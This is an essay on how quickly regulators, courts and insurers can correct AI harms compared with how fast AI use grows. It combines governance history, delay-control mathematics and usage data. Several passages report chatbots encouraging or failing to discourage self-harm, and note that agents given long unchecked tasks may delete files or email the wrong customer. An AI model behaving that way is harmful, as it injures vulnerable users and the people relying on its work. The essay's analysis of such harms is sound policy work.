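# Can institutions correct AI harms as fast as deployment creates them?

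## What error correction means and why its speed matters

In the governance of technology, error correction means finding and reducing the harms that a product or practice causes. Regulators, courts, insurers and professional bodies do most of this work. They also try to prevent harm, as when a drug agency requires trials before it licenses a medicine, but error correction deals with the harms that prevention misses. Sociologists and lawyers have argued for a century about how quickly institutions correct errors. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument because a company can release a new system to millions of people within months, while a statute or lawsuit usually takes years.

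Suppose 200,000 people start taking a new drug each year. It damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, which a trial with two thousand volunteers could easily miss. The first patient falls ill soon after the launch. Her doctor blames alcohol, and the next patient's doctor blames a painkiller. Fourteen months after the first patient fell ill, a hospital pharmacist sends the drug agency the first report naming the drug as a suspect. Those fourteen months are the *detection delay*, the time from the first harm to the first recorded signal of it.

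One report can't establish that the drug caused a liver injury, since people who take the drug also drink and take painkillers. Researchers need another twenty months to compare them with similar patients who never took it, and to persuade other specialists that the drug caused the injuries. This is the *attribution delay*, from the first signal to an accepted finding about the cause. The agency hears the manufacturer's objections, drafts a restriction and after eight months orders regular blood tests for everyone on the drug. This is the *decision delay*, from an accepted cause to a binding rule, judgment, recall or refusal of insurance cover. The *compliance delay*, from the order to a measurable fall in liver injuries, lasts ten more months because some doctors miss the notice and some patients skip the tests.

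The whole sequence is an *error-correction loop*, and the time from first harm to measurable reduction, 52 months in this case, is the *loop time*. At 200 injuries a year, about 870 patients suffer liver damage during the loop. The four delays add up, so saving six months at any stage would spare about a hundred patients. Even if the agency ruled within a week of the scientists' finding, it would be acting after 34 months of injuries. These figures assume steady sales. If the number of patients grows during the loop, each month of delay injures more people than the one before, so a loop time that was tolerable for one technology may be intolerable for another.

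Real correction loops don't always follow a neat sequence. An agency may suspend a product over suspected harm before anyone has established the cause. A judge may decide both cause and remedy in one ruling. Some loops are never completed, because no one reports the harm or because the people required to comply fail to do so.

### Who corrects what

Regulators can affect the most people because they make and enforce general rules. One order changes the treatment of every patient on the drug. Courts act only when somebody sues, and they start from a single dispute. They make the party at fault compensate the injured, and their decision can set a *precedent*, which later courts must follow or choose to follow. In his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland describes how judges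 draw the principle out of old rules and decisions and apply it to new facts. He adds that people often settle disputes privately while considering what a court would probably do, so a precedent can also affect disputes that never go to court.

Insurers price a risk or refuse to cover it. An underwriter who sees claims rising can double the manufacturer's premium before anyone has proved what went wrong, but can respond only to losses that lead to claims. Professional bodies set standards of practice and discipline members who fall below them. A college of physicians, for example, would add the blood tests to its guidelines. Such standards may not change much. In an essay on codes of conduct in the same volume, Brian Rappert judged that codes had tended to record existing practice rather than change it, although drafting them did raise awareness.

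Refunding a cheated customer corrects one error, as does sanctioning a lawyer whose brief cites cases that a chatbot invented. Neither by itself corrects the source of the errors, which keeps producing them for other people. To correct the source, someone has to redesign the product or impose a rule on everyone who uses it. A court may sanction lawyers within weeks, but if the number of invented citations keeps rising, the source has not been corrected. Payments for single errors can also prompt a redesign, but only if they are large and regular enough to make redesigning cheaper than paying.

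### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

American industry went through that change, and the sociologist William Ogburn used it to support a general theory. In 1922 he named the delay between a new condition and the adjustment to it *cultural lag*. Ogburn distinguished a society's material culture (its machines, factories and houses) from its adaptive culture (the customs and laws by which people adjust to those things). He thought material culture usually changes first, though not always, so for a time people live with new machines under old rules.

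His fullest example is workplace accidents. When most Americans farmed or worked by hand, accidents were few and the ordinary law of negligence, under which the person at fault pays, worked well enough. Railways and factories multiplied the accidents. Meanwhile, from about 1840, judges accepted defences that freed an employer from liability if the worker had taken on the risk with the job, had been careless himself, or had been hurt by a workmate's carelessness. States later narrowed these defences, but insurers in New York still paid on only about one in eight reported injuries. Workmen's compensation, an almost automatic payment at the employer's expense, finally replaced the lawsuits.

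Ogburn estimated that the United States needed workers' compensation laws by 1850–70, but most industrial states did not have them until about 1915, a lag of around half a century. Projecting the accident rates of 1913 backwards, he estimated that 300,000 men were killed in industrial jobs between 1870 and 1910. Germany had compensation in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy cannot explain the delay. He attributed it partly to the fact that one class of people felt the need, while the whole of society had to make the change through its legislatures. Once each accident became a cost of production, employers had a reason to prevent it. Accident frequency in one group of iron and steel plants fell by about half in the years after 1912, though Ogburn did not credit the laws alone.

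The weak point is the starting date, because there is no recorded date on which a country *ought* to have passed a law. Ogburn chose 1870 partly because comparable census figures began there. Critics called the whole concept subjective, but according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it lasted a long time because it let scholars take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. Loop time avoids some of this difficulty because it starts from an injury and doesn't depend on an opinion about what the law should have been. But people can still disagree about what counts as a harm, and they may identify the first case only years later.

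Quicker legislation may not be enough to solve the problem Ogburn described. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In what is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, people can still control a technology while it is young, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

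Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, and so neglect much of what he wanted done about it. He wanted societies to make decisions in small steps, keep alternatives available and prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to undo. His concept of insensitivity to error is close to loop time. A technology is insensitive to error if people can discover and remedy a mistaken decision quickly and the mistake does little damage. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power and system-built tower blocks, which had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI is harder to classify because a developer can alter a model overnight, but a hospital or bank that has rebuilt its work around the model cannot change as quickly.

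The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor who co-edited the 2011 volume, argued in it that the gap was widening because computing power and biological knowledge were growing exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts were reacting more slowly than in earlier decades. He also blamed a habit of drafting laws as though nothing would change. For instance, the US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to the ozone standard then in force, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard.

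Marchant's growth curves measure what technology can do, not how many people use it or how many it harms. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach observed that "there has always been a pacing problem" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018), but he and others worry that change has now sped up so much that traditional legal methods struggle more than ever.

### Why regulators wait

Part of the lag is deliberate. Regulators need evidence of what a technology does, and much of it appears only once many people use the technology. Margan calls this the *information problem* in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries. Some new technologies fail early, and writing rules for them is wasted effort. Regulators also expect their rules to last for years without changes, so they are reluctant to write one before they are sure. While regulators wait, the use that produces the evidence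 also causes injuries.

The European Union began legislating early with its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). After ChatGPT's release, negotiators were still disputing how to treat general-purpose models in the last weeks of their 2023 talks, though the early start had at least given them a text to amend.

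*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred experts helped prepare, calls today's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Margan doubts that waiting for a technology to mature is still safe with AI, because the systems may have changed again by the time a rule takes effect.

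### Three kinds of governance lag

Measuring correction time from the moment of an injury can miss other delays. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) identifies three lags in governing robots and other machines that use AI to perceive and act in the physical world. *Observational lag* is the time until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* is the time until support reaches the workers or regions that lose out. Observational lag could arise in a warehouse, for example, if robots take over the carrying while people keep picking and packing. Employment statistics would not show the change because everyone keeps a job, although hours and wages may already be falling.

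For Liu, the institutional lag ends with a new enforceable duty, a formal review, a funded adjustment scheme or the delivery of material support, but not with public statements or preliminary consultations. A formal review would not end the decision delay, however, because a review binds nobody. Observational lag overlaps with detection and part of attribution. Distributive lag has no counterpart among the four delays. It is a useful addition because an agency can stop a dangerous drug from doing more harm while the patients already injured get no compensation.

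Liu also wants to measure coverage as well as response time, because a regulator may respond promptly to every deployment it can see but see only a small share of them. Liu proposes these measures but does not yet report figures for them. Robots that run on general AI models are mostly still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and Liu presents the argument as forward-looking.

### Three answers about AI

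People who compare institutional delay with the pace of AI disagree about how much to worry, and their answers fall roughly into three camps.

Some say the lag between AI harms and their correction is new and dangerous, and *The Moral Check* (2026) calls it an "unprecedented velocity gap". MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

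Others, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in "AI as Normal Technology", argue that AI spreads through working life slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. Even Liu, who fears the lag, accepts that robots may spread more slowly than their models improve, because each site needs capital, safety certification and redesigned work.

A third camp considers some lag useful because early rules are often wrong. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) advises that in many cases lawmakers facing a widening gap should wait and see where problems arise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of injury, contract and fraud can already deal with AI, and that hasty statutes lock in early designs and protect the firms powerful enough to shape the legislation.

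## How to compare the speed of correction with the speed of deployment

People in all three camps talk about the speed of AI and of institutions, but they often compare things that have no common measure. A useful comparison needs the loop time (D) and the *doubling time* (T) for the same harm. The doubling time is how long it takes for *exposure*, the amount of use in which the harm could occur, to double. Dividing D by T gives the number of times exposure doubles before correction arrives.

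### The procedure

The comparison starts with one specific harm. "Harm from chatbots" is too broad, because a chatbot that invents a legal citation and one that encourages suicide have different victims and need different remedies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing the harm as a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. Its worked example covers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

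The next step is to choose the unit of exposure, which should count the occasions on which the harm could happen. In this example the unit is conversations about self-harm, and for software that screens job applicants it would be applications. Counting users is easier but can mislead. If the users of a coding tool start giving it ten times as many tasks, exposure rises tenfold while the number of users stays the same. Exposure to deliberate harms is even harder to count, because attackers do not report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because they had no usable count.

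Two estimates of exposure, taken t months apart, give the doubling time:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(later exposure / earlier exposure)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Mengesha and colleagues estimate four million conversations about self-harm in 2024 and twelve million in 2025. Exposure tripled in twelve months, so T is about 7.6 months.

The next step is to estimate the four delays and add them to get D. If two stages overlapped, counting straight from the first harm to the measurable fall is safer. The last step is to compare D with T. If D is a small fraction of T, exposure has hardly grown by the time correction arrives, but if D is several times T, most of the harm happens near the end of the loop.

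### What delay costs while use is growing

Suppose that harm per use stays the same, so that monthly harm doubles whenever exposure does. If h0 is the harm in the first month, then after D months the monthly harm is

h0 × 2^(D/T)

and the total over the whole loop, which comes from integrating that curve from zero to D, is

h0 × (T / ln 2) × (2^(D/T) − 1)

The table applies both formulas to a 36-month loop and shows how much harm a 30-month loop would have allowed. The doubling time of eight months is close to that of ChatGPT's weekly users during 2025, and twenty months represents a slower spread.

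| Exposure | Monthly harm after 36 months (first month = 1) | Total over 36 months, in months of initial harm | Total over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 36 | 30 |
| Doubles every 20 months | 3.5 | 72 | 53 |
| Doubles every 8 months | 23 | 250 | 144 |

Finishing a correction six months sooner prevents six months' worth of harm at the initial rate if exposure is constant. It prevents 19 months' worth if exposure doubles every twenty months, and 106 months' worth if it doubles every eight. Faster growth makes the reduction larger because the six months removed are the last ones in the correction loop, when harm is highest. When exposure doubles every eight months, more than half of the total harm occurs in the last eight months.

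The drug in the earlier example injured about 870 patients over 52 months of steady sales. If the number of patients had doubled every twenty months instead, the same delays would have produced about 2,400 injuries.

### Correcting on old information

So far we have treated correction as a single event that ends the harm, but institutions often make a series of adjustments instead. A regulator tightens a rule when complaints rise and relaxes it when they fall, responding each time to harm that has already happened. Engineers call this feedback control with delay and have worked out when it fails.

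Let x be the amount by which monthly harm exceeds the level people will tolerate. Without correction, x grows at a rate r, which equals ln 2 / T. Institutions push it down in proportion to what it was D months ago, with a strength k:

rate of change of x now = r × (x now) − k × (x as it stood D months ago)

Without a delay, any correction strength k greater than the growth rate r would bring the harm down, but a delay means that correction can also be too strong. Institutions then keep tightening after the harm has fallen and relax after it has started to rise again, and each swing is larger than the last. The range of strengths that work narrows as the delay D grows and disappears when D reaches 1/r, or about 1.44 doubling times. This limit is 29 months if the doubling time T is 20 months, and 11.5 months if T is 8 months. No strength of correction stabilises the harm at longer delays, so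 a 36-month loop is too slow in both cases.

The delay D reaches its tolerable limit when x oscillates forever without growing or shrinking. If ω is the frequency of the oscillation, the equation then requires k × cos(ωD) = r and k × sin(ωD) = ω. Together these give D = arctan(ω/r) / ω, where ω is the square root of k² − r². The limit is longest, at 1/r, when k is only just above r. It falls as k rises, so institutions that correct harder need more recent information. If k is twice r, the limit is about 0.6/r, which is 17 months for the slower growth and 7 for the faster.

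Hwang and Hwang, in *On Stabilization of First-Order Plus Dead-Time Unstable Processes Using PID Controllers*, derive the same delay limit of 1/r for industrial processes that are unstable without control. They also show that the limit rises to (1 + kd)/r if the controller responds to the trend as well as the level, where kd is the strength of the response to the trend and must stay below 1. Ho, Silva and colleagues, in *Real and Complex Stabilization*, confirm that the ceiling is 2/r for all controllers that respond to the level, the trend and the accumulated past. That ceiling is 58 months for T = 20 and 23 months for T = 8, so a 36-month loop could control the slower growth but not the faster. Responding to the accumulated past doesn't help, and in Hwang and Hwang's calculations it shortened the tolerable delay. On this model, an agency should pay more attention to whether monthly complaints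 are accelerating than to the total it has received.

All these limits assume that the controller knows exactly how the process behaves. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) calculated that if a government is unsure how well its measures work, the delay must be less than 0.225 doubling times, which would be 4.5 months for T = 20 and under two months for T = 8. In the four outbreaks he studied, cases were doubling every four to six days just before the lockdowns took effect, and the delay was nine to twelve days. He concluded that governments could not reliably hold an outbreak at a chosen level by adjusting restrictions, although he noted that no theorem rules out every possible policy. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) also reports that control becomes unstable if the delay is too long compared with the average infectious period.

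*Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching* (2020) simulates a government that imposes a lockdown when infections cross a threshold and lifts it when they fall back. When the government relied on data two weeks old, infections overshot the threshold in a series of waves that could infect 3–5% of the population, roughly twenty times the threshold.

One of the two policies that escape the limit is a measure strong enough to reverse the growth outright. It works even after a long delay because nobody has to fine-tune it, but the delay determines how bad the harm gets before it falls. Casella calculated that active cases peaked at eight times their number at the start of lockdown in Italy and ten times in France, partly because patients stayed ill for weeks. For a product, the equivalent would be a recall or a ban, which would also stop its harmless uses. The delay limit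 matters most to institutions that want to keep a product in use while reducing its harm.

A regulator can also act on a forecast of present harm instead of an old count. A perfect forecast would remove the limit, but errors compound over a long delay. A regulator who believes that exposure doubles every ten months, when it doubles every eight, will expect twelvefold growth over 36 months and get 23-fold growth.

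If harm is not growing, there is no such limit on how long correction can be delayed. A system that is already stable tolerates any delay, because doing nothing keeps it stable (*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, 2018). The harm does not grow out of control, but people still suffer it every month until correction comes.

### Where the arithmetic fails

These figures illustrate how delay and growth combine, but they are a poor forecast of any real AI harm because exponential growth eventually stops. If one person in ten already uses a product, the number of users can grow at most tenfold, so the 23-fold rise in the table would also require each user to use it more.

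Harm per use can also fall. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots gave harmful or inadequate replies in 2.4 million conversations about self-harm in 2024 and in 4 million in 2025. Harm grew about 1.7-fold while exposure grew threefold, so the share of these conversations with such replies fell from about 60% to a third. Harm doubled in about sixteen months, roughly twice as long as exposure took. Over a 36-month loop, monthly harm would grow 27-fold if it kept pace with exposure, but less than fivefold at its own rate. Where counts of the harm exist, it is better to use their doubling time than that of exposure.

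Even yearly totals hide changes within the year. OpenAI's figures imply that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after the company had released GPT-5 and then updated it. The estimated number of Americans using chatbots each week grew sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. Multiplying the rate of undesired replies by the number of users shows that the monthly number of bad conversations ended 2025 about where it started 2024, after rising far higher in between. OpenAI itself made most of that correction within a few months by changing its product, though we cannot tell from the figures how far fear of lawsuits or bad publicity pushed it.

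The evidence here is thin because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply ChatGPT's rates to every other chatbot. After allowing for rough margins of error, they estimated a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The trend was too weak to classify in the remaining cases.

A developer may also replace a product before any ruling on it arrives. If the new model lacks the fault, the late ruling does the public little harm, but if it has inherited the fault, the fault remains uncorrected, and restarting the measurement at each release would hide how long it has lasted.

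The opposite mistake is to count a harm as corrected too soon. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulated firms adapt, for example by splitting a system into parts that fall below a legal threshold or by passing the risk to their customers. Harm then falls where the regulator is looking but rises elsewhere. Paz bases this argument on the theory of complex systems and does not measure how often such shifts happen. Even so, the possibility is a good reason to define the harm by what happens to people rather than by product or legal category.

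### Common mistakes

The most common comparison is between model releases and the passage of statutes. Bengio and colleagues contrast capabilities that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and implement, and *The Moral Check* plots an exponential curve for capability against a straight line for oversight. The two lines have no common unit, and neither measures harm. Releasing a model harms nobody until people use it, and existing laws against fraud already apply to fraud committed with a newly released model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about far graver dangers, defines a gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them, but warns that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate.

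The pace of releases does matter if a new technique weakens an existing rule. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so these rules may not cover a capable model whose training stayed under the threshold.

Expert opinion can't replace measurement either. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a survey on European AI policy in which most respondents expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade. One respondent objected that the lag is "an old argument and not universally true". Neither view includes an estimate of how long it takes to correct any particular harm.

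Raw counts of *incidents*, events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, are an unreliable guide to growth. They rise when journalists take more interest, when more people use AI, or when each use becomes more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for the self-harm example and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries each covered large numbers of people or chatbots, so the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

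Another mistake is to measure correction by the slowest institution. A statute may take five years, but if an insurer's refusal of cover makes a hospital withdraw a faulty tool after ten months, the correction loop there took ten months. Measuring by the fastest institution would be just as misleading if it only compensated one victim. Partial corrections also count. In the case where exposure doubles every eight months, a fix after one year that halves harm per use cuts total harm over 36 months from 250 times the initial monthly harm to about 135 times. However, eight months after the fix, growth has returned monthly harm to its level just before the fix.

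Finally, people can underestimate the typical loop time by adding up the median length of each stage. Suppose each of the four stages is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 30 months, regardless of how long the others take. Each median is 6 months, so the medians add up to 24. But a loop finishes within 24 months only if no stage takes 30, which happens about one time in five, and the median loop takes 45 months.

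Average loop times are similarly misleading when harm is growing. If one loop takes 18 months and another takes 54, the average is 36. If exposure doubles every eight months, the two loops allow 43 and 1,231 months' worth of harm at the initial rate. The average of those two figures is 637, compared with the 250 in the table for a 36-month loop. It is better to calculate the harm for a range of plausible loop times. The range should include loops that never finish, because a median based only on completed corrections makes institutions look faster than they are.

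## How fast AI spreads and changes

The doubling time in those formulas depends on which speed one measures. "The speed of AI" can mean how quickly models gain abilities, how often companies release new ones, how quickly people start using them, or how quickly people start relying on them for serious decisions. These speeds need not move together. In the year to autumn 2026, ChatGPT gained users more slowly than before, while AI models took on longer tasks and OpenAI released a new version every few weeks.

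### Which speed drives which harm

Capability matters most for deliberate attacks. A single criminal group with a model that can break into hospital networks could do great damage, so the harm may begin long before the model is widely used.

New model releases change how much harm each use of AI does. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, all its users are exposed to the new model's faults at the same time. OpenAI's updates in 2025 made ChatGPT's replies about self-harm much safer within a few months, and a bad update could reverse that improvement just as quickly.

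Harms from ordinary use, such as wrong medical advice, grow with adoption because more conversations produce more bad answers. In hospitals, courts, banks and armies, the risk depends more on how heavily people rely on AI. A doctor who reads a model's suggestion and then examines the patient herself puts the patient at little risk. If she gets busy and stops checking, the risk rises even though the number of users stays the same. Reliance is hard to measure because usage logs record that she opened the tool but not whether she checked its answer.

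### Slower growth in users

ChatGPT's weekly users doubled about every eight months between November 2023 and October 2025, then grew more slowly. At an OpenAI conference in October 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. Coconote's transcript of the speech ties that number to the company's first such conference, in November 2023. OpenAI (2025) gave the new figure as more than 800 million, so users had doubled three times in 23 months. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the number at 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months since the previous autumn.

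Growth was less steady in between. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, and the number was doubling about every nine months until October. Growth from 800 million to one billion then took almost ten months, a doubling time of about 30 months. The Information reported that OpenAI was nearing one billion seven months after its target date, and CTV News mentioned stronger competition. People who switch to a rival chatbot are still using AI, so growth in chatbot use as a whole may have slowed less than ChatGPT's growth.

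OpenAI reported another 200 million weekly users only two months later, which would put the doubling time back under eight months. Growth may have recovered, but OpenAI's phrase "our collective 1.2B weekly users" could also include people who use only its other products. In that case, ChatGPT itself is growing more slowly than it would with a 20-month doubling time.

Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population already uses AI in some countries, so the number of users there can't double. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share is probably still below 10%.

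### Faster growth in use

Companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products send text to the models through an API, a connection between pieces of software. OpenAI counts this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives the 2023 rate as 200 million tokens a minute, while Coconote's transcript gives 300 million. The API was handling six billion a minute by October 2025, and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute by spring 2026. From either starting figure, the rate doubled about every five months throughout, with no sign of the slowdown in user growth.

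Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, accelerated from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | November 2023 to October 2025 | 8 months |
| OpenAI weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 20 months |
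| Tokens through OpenAI's API | November 2023 to spring 2026 | about 5 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 2024 | 7 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 2025 | 5 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | early 2026 | 4 months |

Token use and revenue do not measure how many opportunities for harm there are. An agent, which is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question, so some of the growth reflects longer tasks rather than more tasks.

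AI agents can now complete longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person twelve hours, but an 80% chance only if the task takes a person no more than about 70 minutes. If someone gives such an agent a day's work and checks only the result, the agent has many chances to delete the wrong file or email the wrong customer.

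Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had more than two million weekly users in spring 2026. By September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, which also handles documents and data analysis, together had more than 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The later figure includes an extra product, so the two cannot be used to calculate a doubling time, but agents have clearly spread well beyond a small group of programmers.

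### Faster improvement and frequent releases

The best evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

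The public evidence for METR's estimate is an index of test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

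Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much that evidence adds. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Epoch AI, a research group, offers some independent support. It found acceleration on three of four measures of capability across the field, which it attributes to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

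Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, so if only the methods are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' time. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work must speed up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up today is about tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate depends heavily on how she weighs experiments against researchers' time, though it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

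Outsiders cannot see some of this progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress and one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator who judges the pace by released products will therefore be late to notice a change.

OpenAI alone released at least seven numbered versions of its main model line in the twelve months to early December 2026. GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February. GPT-5.4 was out by spring, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 by late September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol was one of 25 launches on a single day in September. GPT-6.2 followed in November. That is about one new version every seven weeks, counting all variants of a number as one version. At that rate, OpenAI would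 release about 21 versions during a 36-month correction loop.

### Why diffusion may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are a poor guide to how much time institutions have. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to start using the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take "decades, not years", as it did with electricity and computers.

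Safety is one reason AI spreads slowly in high-stakes decisions. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the software company Epic predicted sepsis well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its test results partly depended on cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

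Organisations also change slowly. Electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Developers also cannot learn by making millions of mistakes when those mistakes could do serious harm. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to be safe enough for public roads. Where such caution is not enough, the law adds further limits, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices.

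In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

METR's finding does not refute this argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor say holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They are also unwilling to accept weak evidence in their favour, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they found it strange that disappointment with a single model, GPT-5, had won them converts. They later helped write a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability lags behind, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports.

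### How well the argument holds up

The best recent support comes from software, where AI has spread fastest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If other work took half of the original time, output could at most double. METR (2026), which surveyed people who use AI at work, adds that measures of speed can overstate value because people also do extra tasks that were not worth doing before. Releases and downloads are a better guide to public harm than coding activity because code has to be used to hurt anyone.

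Medicine supports the argument less clearly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to Prospect, but it also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. The increase shows that AI has not replaced the clinic's radiologists, but it doesn't measure how many scans a model has influenced.

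Other evidence suggests that AI can spread faster. By 2025, 47% of developers were using AI tools every day, and Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code. Newsweek reported in November that the AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so Maven does not contradict them, but it means that their timeline of decades cannot be assumed for one of the most dangerous uses of AI.

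Some critics object to calling AI "normal". A writer in Prospect sympathises with the argument but worries about the word. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who has a commercial stake, argues that societies cannot treat AI as normal if it advances as far as he expects. They may be right, but if AI spreads slowly, institutions would have time to respond whether or not it resembles electricity.

A more serious problem for the argument is that its limits work only where someone controls whether a system can be used. A hospital can test a diagnostic system for two years while its doctors ask a chatbot questions on their phones. People in a suicidal crisis use a consumer product that no medical regulator has approved for that purpose. These high-stakes uses can spread as fast as a free app. Even this control can fail, as when hospitals discovered the sepsis tool's weakness only after they had started using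 it.

### Where exposure doubles in months, and where in years

Exposure is growing fastest where software calls on AI directly or agents do the work. Judging by tokens and revenue, this use appears to be doubling every four to five months, a pace that cannot last. If it kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 150-fold during a 36-month correction loop. Harm to the public should grow more slowly, because much of the extra code never reaches anyone.

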